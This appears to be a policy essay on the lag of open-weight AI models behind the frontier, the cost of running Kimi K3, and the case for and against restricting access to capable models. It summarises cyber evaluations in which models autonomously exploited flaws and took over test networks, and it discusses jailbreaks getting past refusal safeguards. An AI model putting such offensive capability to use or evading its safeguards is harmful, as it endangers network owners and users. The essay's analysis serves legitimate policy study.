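A lag in months measures how long open-weight models took to reach a level that closed models have already passed, not how long they will need to reach the present frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 was already at 60. AISI adds a similar warning to its own estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had measured, and how quickly open-weight models caught up with earlier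 closed models does not show how soon they will match those jumps. If they are slow to do so, the lag will lengthen, and Epoch AI's October figure is at least consistent with a lengthening lag.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. By some measures, K3 almost closed the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking for building web interfaces, and Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

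K3 did much worse at breaking into computers. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code, while K3 turned none. The two institutes ran only a few tests and did not say how many months K3 lagged. Still, the results show that an open-weight model can nearly match the frontier in one skill and be well behind in another, in this case the one that most worries governments.

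Anyone may download K3, but running it takes a lot of memory. Moonshot published its 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, and at half a byte each they fill 1.4 terabytes. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, estimates that this version needs about 1.56 terabytes to run. For each token, K3 uses only 16 of the 896 "experts" in its network, plus two that are always active, according to SemiAnalysis. This saves a great deal of calculation but no memory, since the next token may need different experts.

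AI chips usually come in servers of eight. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, and Nvidia's newer B300 has 288.

| | Memory | Servers of eight H100s | Servers of eight B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | about 1.56 TB | 3 | 1 |
| 8 bits, weights alone | 2.8 TB | 5 | 2 |

The 8-bit row is mostly of theoretical interest, because storing 4-bit numbers in 8 bits adds no information. H100s can also hold the 4-bit weights, but must convert them to another format while running, which takes extra work. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental company Vast.ai, likewise says that one server of eight B300s is enough, and that buying one is too expensive for many teams. At $25,000 per H100, the 24 chips in the three older servers would cost $600,000.

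Renting avoids that outlay. Thunder Compute advertises machines with H100s or the older A100s from $1.09 an hour. If that rate is for one chip, 24 chips cost about $26 an hour, or $19,000 for a month of continuous use. This is a minimum, since the lowest rate is probably for the A100. B300s cost more. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, a server of eight costs $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month, and each extra dollar per chip per hour adds $5,760 to the monthly bill.

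A host charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the job that cost $37.50 with Mythos Preview costs $4.50 with K3, though K3 would do it less well if the job were finding security flaws. Renting the server costs $40 an hour, enough to buy almost nine such jobs from a host, so a renter would have to run about nine an hour, day and night, before a private copy became cheaper. Hosts can charge so little because they share each machine among many customers, while someone who rents a server alone pays for every idle hour.

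Open-weight models are usually cheaper to use than closed ones of similar ability. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, on five of seven tests and more expensive on the other two. The performance effect also applies to open-weight developers, whose best models are becoming more expensive. By Epoch AI's averaging method, DeepSeek V3 cost $0.48 per million tokens in December 2024, V4 Pro cost about $2.20 in the spring of 2026, and K3 costs $6.

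### For whom cost still decides

Most people in rich countries can now afford occasional use of a model near the frontier, since a few dollars buys a long session with K3. Cost matters more to those who use a model constantly, such as a small software company whose AI agents work all day. At ten jobs an hour, that company would pay $45 an hour for K3 and about $150 an hour for Fable 5.

That speed also determines who can run a model without relying on a host. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines, or a security team whose work hosted models refuse, needs a private copy, which for K3 costs tens of thousands of dollars a month. Some can accept a weaker model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, a hobbyist who will never run K3 at home may be able to run a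 model about as good by the summer of 2027.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. That price may deter a curious teenager, but not a well-funded attacker such as a criminal gang or a government.

Permission may stop being the main barrier to using Mythos Preview's abilities before cost does. If open-weight models match it after a lag like those measured so far, anyone will be able to download its equivalent within months of its announcement. But if costs fall at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, the hobbyist with $1 an hour to spend would still have to wait until late 2027 or 2028 to use it as often as they liked.

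## The case for restricting who may run the most capable models

The argument for restricting a model is that some people would use it to do serious harm, and that keeping it from the public for a while would prevent enough of that harm to be worth the cost. It rests on four premises:

1. The model adds seriously to what attackers can do.
2. Safeguards alone will not prevent this.
3. Restriction reduces harm more than it hampers defence.
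4. Delay is worth having even if the capability later spreads.

All four concern a particular model at a particular time. They could justify withholding Mythos Preview in April 2026 but not a year later, when anyone might be able to download an equally capable model. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where testers can let a model attack a simulated company without hurting anyone.

### What Mythos Preview could do

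A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or procedure that uses it. A flaw is of little use to an attacker until somebody writes an exploit, which could take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests at Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system with no internet connection, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to weed out trivial reports. Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely.

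Earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, the researchers ran the models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, and Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

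The model also reduced the expertise an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. One exploit that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

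Anthropic was testing its own product, and it could describe few of the flaws because over 99% of them had no patch yet. But it published cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished reports so that outsiders can later confirm it had them. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The model also failed at times. For example, it found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' machines separate but could not turn it into a working attack.

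*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

### The December test of the Astra models

That network was small and weakly defended, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) had planted a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way through. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National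 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

AISI tested three OpenAI models, with no human help and with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

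Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated controls but no security staff to respond to an intruder. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

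The result is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a fairly well-protected network from the inside when nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside or avoid being caught. AISI plans to test inside and outside starting points separately in the next version.

Another evaluation suggests that avoiding detection may be harder for AI models than exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%, respectively. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

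That last finding appears to conflict with OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI believes its results support this rating for both Astra models. The two evaluators may both be right about what they saw, because they used different targets and a setup error made AISI's easier. AISI also warns that its results are a minimum, because a model might do better with other tools or more time.

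### Marginal risk

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt the first premise, because attackers already have other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual version of this doubt. It proposes judging an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as search engines. An assessor first identifies a specific threat, then asks how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences cope. After that, the assessor looks for evidence that the model increases the risk and considers how hard it would be to defend against the increase. The same reasoning works for a closed model.

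By this standard, Mythos Preview's marginal risk in April was large for writing exploits, because the best Claude model on public sale almost never wrote one in the Firefox test. The risk was smaller for finding flaws, because Opus 4.6 had already found serious ones almost everywhere Carlini and colleagues looked. Marginal risk also depends on the attacker, since a state agency with its own hackers gains less from such a model than a criminal gang with none.

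In the December test, both Astra models could do much more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra only in speed and price. If developers compare each new model only with the most recent one, each increase in capability may look small even as the total grows very large. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, makes this criticism of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. OpenAI had tested the model by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks, and released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. The paper calls that comparison a moving target and notes that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. One remedy would be to also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025, which would show the total increase.

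Generally available models are improving quickly. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells automated security testing, reports on whether such models could find a critical flaw in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. None could in May 2026. One found it in July for $43, and another run in September cost about $4. The evidence covers a single flaw and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result, but it shows that a capability that justifies restricting a model may become widely available within months.

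In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thought their tools gave a typical attacker no new ability.

Almost none of the marginal risk here comes from new abilities, but the NCSC also found that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A gang that can attack fifty companies instead of five does more harm without learning anything new, so the first premise doesn't require a model to do something no human could. The same report complicates the case for restricting frontier models in particular, since many of these attackers seem to have managed with weaker ones.

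### Biology

In biology, the worry is that a model could guide someone with modest training through work that used to need an expert. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues described a broad consensus that future models would very probably give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, including in creating new pathogens. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers had added safeguards to their models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

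The first premise is less well supported for biology than for cybersecurity, where testers have watched models carry out whole attacks. In biology, failing to rule out a danger does not establish that it exists, and correct written answers do not show that a beginner could do the laboratory work, which takes materials, equipment and practice that no chatbot supplies.

People who favour restriction can reply that the worst outcome is far worse in biology and that there is no equivalent of a software update for people already exposed to a disease. That makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, though some evidence is still needed. Restricting access too much can also do serious harm, because the knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen overlaps with what researchers need to make vaccines.

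### Whether safeguards are enough

The second premise is hard to dispute for open-weight models, whose holders can remove the safeguards. It is open to question for hosted models, whose safeguards have improved. In an OpenAI test using jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cybersecurity requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If this progress continues, a company might be able to sell a dangerous model to everyone and block the dangerous uses.

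But an attacker can try again. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and the host has two advantages that this calculation leaves out. The host can suspend an account that keeps trying, and a long attack needs many successful answers rather than one. On the other hand, a jailbreak that works may keep working until the host notices it. Attackers also share methods, and the illegal resellers in the NCSC's report let people use a hosted model without the host knowing who they are. Even strict safeguards can fail, as Fable 5's did when they were reportedly bypassed.

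OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence against this premise. It put GPT-6.2 Astra on public sale in November 2026 despite rating it Critical, and Thesis9 reports that the company tightened the safeguards first. It evidently thinks safeguards can make such a model fit for the public. But it does not rely on safeguards alone, since it reserves a version with fewer refusals for approved security users. By early December, the public version had been on sale for less than three weeks, too short a time to show whether the safeguards hold.

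Safeguards probably stop most casual misuse and some determined misuse. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one success could do. Refusing 91.5% of requests for help would be excellent for spam, but not for attacks on a power grid.

### Attackers and defenders

Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it to protect themselves. Anthropic itself argues that the abilities that make such models dangerous also make them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. The third premise therefore requires a reason to think attackers would gain more from general access than defenders would.

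*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, that supports restricting access. An attack has a clear test of success, because the exploit either works or does not, so automated tools can keep trying until something works. Defence often has no such test. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a failed repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. If everyone got the same model on the same day, attackers could therefore put it to full use sooner than defenders.

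Defenders also differ greatly in how many people they protect. When the maker of a web browser fixes a flaw that a model found, everyone who installs the update benefits. Releasing a model only to the makers of widely used software can therefore deliver much of its defensive value while giving few potential attackers access. The company releasing it would still need a way to vet those users.

Mythos Preview fits this reasoning unusually well. The Claude models already on sale were good at finding flaws, which is mostly what defenders need, but bad at producing the exploits that attackers need. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore took more from attackers than from defenders. Defenders still lost something, because Mythos Preview found more flaws, and more serious ones, than Opus 4.6 did, and a working exploit helps a defender prove that a flaw needs urgent attention.

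The objection is that most organisations are neither attackers nor makers of important software. A hospital or small company has to look after its own network, and an update from a browser maker will not fix its old machines and careless settings. This matters more after the December test, because Zero Energy involved moving through a company's network, and the people who most need to rehearse that kind of attack are those who run the network. Restriction is also least effective against the strongest attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service, which may be able to steal a model or have its own country's companies build one.

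Many of these organisations could make little use of a frontier model even if they had one, which weakens the objection. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed through longstanding weaknesses, and access to a model would not fix a shortage of money and staff. These organisations can also hire a security firm approved to use the model, but this helps only if the approved firms are numerous and affordable. The third premise therefore becomes less convincing as the list of permitted users gets shorter.

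The case for restriction also weakens with time. Carlini and colleagues compare these models to fuzzers, programs that feed random data into software to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security specialists had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually too, after a difficult transition. If they are right, restriction makes sense during the transition but does harm if it continues afterwards.

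### The adaptation window

The fourth premise depends on what defenders can do in the adaptation window, before a dangerous capability is freely available. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks using the window to prepare is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous AI permanently out of most hands, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons.

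Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who gets a capability becomes harder as more developers can build it, and that the controls block good uses along with bad ones. Alongside such controls, they want society to adapt through measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. Measures against hackers might include replacing old software, watching networks more closely and keeping backups.

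A simple calculation shows what a few months could be worth. Suppose a new model reveals a stock of flaws in existing software, and that defenders fix half of those remaining every three months. After t months, the share still open is

(1/2)^(t/3)

Recent estimates of the open-weight lag in cybersecurity range from roughly four to seven months. If an open-weight model with the same ability arrives after four months, about 40% of the flaws are still unfixed and available to attackers, compared with about 20% after seven months.

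The real benefit could be quite different. Some flaws never get a patch, because the company that made the software has closed or nobody can update the device. If a fifth of flaws are like this, about 52% of the total remain open after four months and 36% after seven. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws. If they add 5% of the original total each month, the number still open never falls much below a quarter of that total, however long the window lasts.

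Counting flaws also overstates safety, since an attacker may need only one. If a company's systems contain ten of the original flaws, each with the same independent chance of being fixed, the chance that all ten are gone is less than 1% after four months and still only about 11% after seven. A patch can also help attackers for a time, because it shows where the flaw was. Mythos Preview wrote exploits from public descriptions and fixes alone, so anyone slow to install an update may be worse off once it is released. However, defenders usually fix the most dangerous flaws first, so the early months are more valuable than the formula suggests.

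It is only an assumption that half the flaws get fixed every three months. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, after about a month of testing, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Anthropic allowed itself up to 135 days, or about four and a half months, between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. An open-weight equivalent released after four months could therefore arrive before some of those deadlines.

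Repairs did speed up later. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update and that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in a month. This is what one would hope to see during an adaptation window. These figures do not show how many flaws remain or how many users have installed the updates, and it is hard to say how much of the work came from restricted models rather than public ones.

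Some critics think the burdens of restriction outweigh its benefit, which they expect to be temporary. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points to the decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation that nuclear nonproliferation has required. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The essay argues that AI has no comparable bottleneck.

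This is a strong argument against trying to stop a capability from spreading permanently, but the fourth premise requires only a delay. A company can withhold its own model for six months without a treaty or inspectors. Delay also prevents some harm, since some attacks never take place and others meet better defences. The objection is stronger against attempts to prolong the delay. One developer's restraint works only until another releases an equally capable model, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to control what other developers publish, including those in other countries.

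## The case for broad access

Supporters of broad access argue that restriction gives too much power to whoever decides on access, leaves users dependent on suppliers who can cut them off, and hurts outside researchers, small firms and defenders most.

Some of these supporters want universal hosted access, in which anyone who pays may use the strongest models. Others want downloadable weights, or at least the legal freedom to publish them. Either can exist without the other. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public but kept its weights private, and anyone may download Kimi K3, although few people can afford to run it. Someone who wants hosted access for everyone can still think it reckless to publish the weights of a model that writes exploits, because a host can keep its filters in place and suspend abusers. Supporters of open weights can accept a company keeping its best model to itself,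 as long as other developers remain free to publish theirs.

### Power

According to the argument from power, a strong model gives its users a large advantage over people without one, so whoever decides on access gains power over everyone else. Few of the people who make that decision are accountable to those they exclude. On this view, access should be broad enough that nobody needs their permission.

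*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, applies this to the response to Mythos Preview, warning that gated releases and export controls "risk consolidating power in a few companies and U.S. agencies". It adds that a government can use safety rules to discipline a company that defies it. That suspicion is natural here because Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models earlier that year. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, compares AI to railways and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", and his main objection to Anthropic's policy of silently weakening some answers was that the company thought the decision was its to make.

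The first premise is hard to reconcile with another claim that supporters of broad access often make, that restriction is futile because open models soon catch up. The Stimson Center itself expects an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. If that is right, any advantage a gatekeeper can grant is brief. The best reply is that the gatekeeper also decides who gets each later model, so its power can last for years even though each advantage expires within months. The value of that power depends on the task, since a six-month lead matters a great deal to someone hunting for software flaws but very little to someone drafting letters.

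Competition limits the power of any one company, since a customer Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI or Google, but it doesn't limit the power of a government with authority over all three.

Elected governments answer only to their own voters, who can't judge a rule they are not allowed to read. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares two ways for a state to claim access to a model. The US executive order of June 2026 sets a classified threshold for the models that the government may preview, while the EU's AI Act gives the EU's AI Office published powers to request information and run evaluations. RUSI makes a similar complaint about tiers of access, asking who sets them, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for the people they exclude. It is also concerned that, without a common standard, each company negotiates with the government alone,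 and one already in dispute with Washington can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request.

But RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, which shows that the argument from power is incomplete. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make gatekeepers more accountable without giving anyone else access to a model. The argument therefore supports broad access only if no gatekeeper will ever be accountable enough. Konwinski comes close to claiming this when he says that democracy rests on "a profound skepticism of concentrated power", but the Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos".

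Broad access would not spread power evenly either, because a company that can afford to run ten thousand copies of a model gets far more from it than a person who can afford one, even if both have permission to use it. Konwinski's proposed research commons, which would have its own computing power, is partly an answer to this.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also fears concentrated power but draws a different conclusion. In a post Anthropic published in July 2026, he says his main concern is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He would therefore keep powerful chips out of China. People in other countries can see that as concentrating power in American hands instead. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, told Fortune that he does not want "two hegemons who each control part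 of the world" (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). People who fear concentrated power can therefore disagree about access because they fear different governments.

Universal hosted access answers only part of the argument from power, because everyone can use the model but the company keeps all the powers of a host. A law could limit these powers by requiring hosts to serve all customers on published terms, as telephone companies must in many countries. Someone who also fears misuse might reasonably prefer this to downloadable weights, which go further by leaving no gatekeeper.

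### Dependence

The second argument is about reliability. People and institutions build their work around models hosted by foreign companies. Those companies or their governments can end the service without users' consent, and a sudden loss could do serious damage. Users therefore need access that no foreign company or government can withdraw.

This worry was mostly hypothetical for AI until June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had "always known, but never really felt" their dependence on American technology. According to EU institutions, the EU gets more than 80% of its technology from outside its borders. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), published three days after the order, gives two precedents from other kinds of software.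 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court, under US sanctions since 2025, has lost access to American digital services.

The immediate damage from the suspension was arguably limited. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a European company lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model it could use, which is small for most office work. But nobody knew in June how long the suspension would last, and a later order could cover more models. A government can also benefit from the threat without carrying it out, because a country whose hospitals and banks run on American models has to consider that threat in every trade dispute.

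Universal hosted access offers little protection against a cut-off. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the general public on the morning of 12 June, and its foreign customers lost the model anyway. The French council says that running American services in French data centres might help in negotiations but would not prevent a cut-off. Downloaded weights do protect users, at least those with the hardware to run them.

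Open-weight models lag behind the frontier, however, so a country that relied on them alone would go without the most capable models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after the order, suggests that "good enough" models will meet many of countries' economic and security goals. It says countries want "AI agency", the ability to carry out choices that serve their interests. They may still want the best models for a few tasks, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

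For those tasks the memo discusses "assured access", under which the United States would guarantee other countries the use of frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. These countries would depend on hosted models, so the bargain would protect them only if the United States kept its guarantee, and the memo reports that other countries often do not see it as a credible long-term partner. The bargain looks most workable for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Even they may be able to use that leverage only once, before American companies find other suppliers.

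Someone who accepts the argument from dependence could therefore want either weights or an enforceable contract, depending mainly on how far they trust Washington.

Open weights also create a dependence, because the strongest ones are Chinese, but it is less immediate than dependence on an American host. The *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes too far when it warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". An American host can switch off a service its customers are using, while a Chinese developer can only stop publishing new models. China's draft export controls make that more plausible, but the copies already in Europe would keep running. European users would slowly fall behind, but they would have months or years to find another supplier.

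### What countries have done about it

Outside the United States and China, governments and companies have responded mostly by building their own models. RUSI lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, Sarvam in South Asia and Falcon in the Middle East. In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Some of these efforts start from foreign weights. Singapore's national programme, for example, uses Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This makes the resulting model cheaper and better suited to local languages, but the next improvement may still have to come from China.

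Europe's plans are the largest. On 3 June, nine days before the export order, the European Commission proposed a package on chips, cloud computing and AI that targets €422 billion of investment over ten years. Nolan reports that the Commission had not decided how to finance it, and that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

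On 19 June the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) says the competition asked for more than 400 billion parameters (weights), and associates that scale with the world's most advanced systems. Meta published a model of that size in July 2024, and Kimi K3 is about seven times larger. Size is a poor measure of ability, but a European model with 400 billion weights would be unlikely to replace Fable 5 for the people who missed it most.

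Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is spending €125 million on a competition to create three European frontier laboratories. It planned to fund ten teams from July 2026, which works out at an average of €12.5 million each. Konwinski puts the full cost of training one new frontier model in the billions. The comparison is a little unfair, because SPRIND hopes the winners will raise much larger sums from investors and find more efficient methods, but it gives an idea of how much they will have to raise or save.

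Computing power may be the harder problem. On 30 November the EU's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the Commission a plan to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that he also recommends a European chip design company and European models for research and cybersecurity. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had set the same target in September.

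One of the bills in the June package aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Suppose Europe has 5 of the world's 100 units of computing power. Tripling that would give it 15 out of 110, or 13.6%, if nobody else built anything. If the rest of the world doubled its capacity, Europe's share would be about 7%. These figures are rough because data centres do much besides AI and newer chips do more work in the same space, but the target requires Europe to grow much faster than everyone else.

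Snabe's plan is also non-binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *追赶中美只需一年多？* (2026) reports that a public consultation on it runs until 22 January 2027, and gives the plan's count of notable models released in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 2 from Europe, including Britain.

These efforts can give countries a fallback that reduces the damage from a cut-off, but they have not given anyone outside the United States and China a replacement for frontier models. *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission's expert forum called other models "an imperfect substitute" and advised the EU to use its market size and industrial strengths to secure access to foreign models as well. Countries could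 also pool their computing power and purchasing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed doing so with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. According to the Stanford memo, such a coalition would probably struggle, partly because the United States could offer its members separate deals. Wachter argues that catching up may not be worth the cost if Europe's models are only a few percentage points worse. That reasoning is sound for a tax office but weaker for an agency that defends networks against attackers with the best models.

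### Knowledge and competition

The third argument is that restricting access does the most harm to outside researchers, small firms and defenders, who can't negotiate access the way a large company usually can. These groups do valuable work that developers would not do themselves. If their losses exceed the harm that restriction prevents, access should be broad.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that people who hold a model's weights can test it before they rely on it, adapt it to their own field, and keep their data private without having to trust a provider's promise. By August 2025, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The essay warns that the alternative to open weights is a "digital feudalism" in which small businesses "rent their digital plows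 from a handful of companies".

The essay argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence. In 2025 it said that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That is no longer true in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview and the Astra models have taken over test networks on their own. The proposed standard may still be a good one, but under it the evidence of late 2026 would justify some restrictions that the essay opposed.

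A developer can object that it could vet researchers and defenders instead of giving everyone access. The Centre for Future Generations suggests letting verified researchers, and only them, download even the weights of the most capable models, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Vetting would meet much of the need, but someone still has to choose the researchers, and an unknown student or a new company will find it harder to qualify than a famous university. The developer may also turn down work that threatens its business, such as training a competing model.

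The most disputed claim is that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Nvidia and others point to Hugging Face, which needed an open model in July because hosted ones would not analyse an attack on it. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei doubts that the claim is necessarily true. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence would take years. The claim is probably true for organisations that protect their own networks and have the staff to use a model well, but false for a population waiting for a vaccine.

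The Stimson Center argues that restricting models draws money and attention away from defences such as patching and stronger systems. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. But vetting by Anthropic costs that agency nothing, and a government could restrict models and fund defence at the same time, so the proposed cut is better evidence that the government neglects defence than that restriction diverts money from it.

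Supporters of open weights often point to open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a faulty line and send everyone a correction. Outsiders still learn a lot from weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

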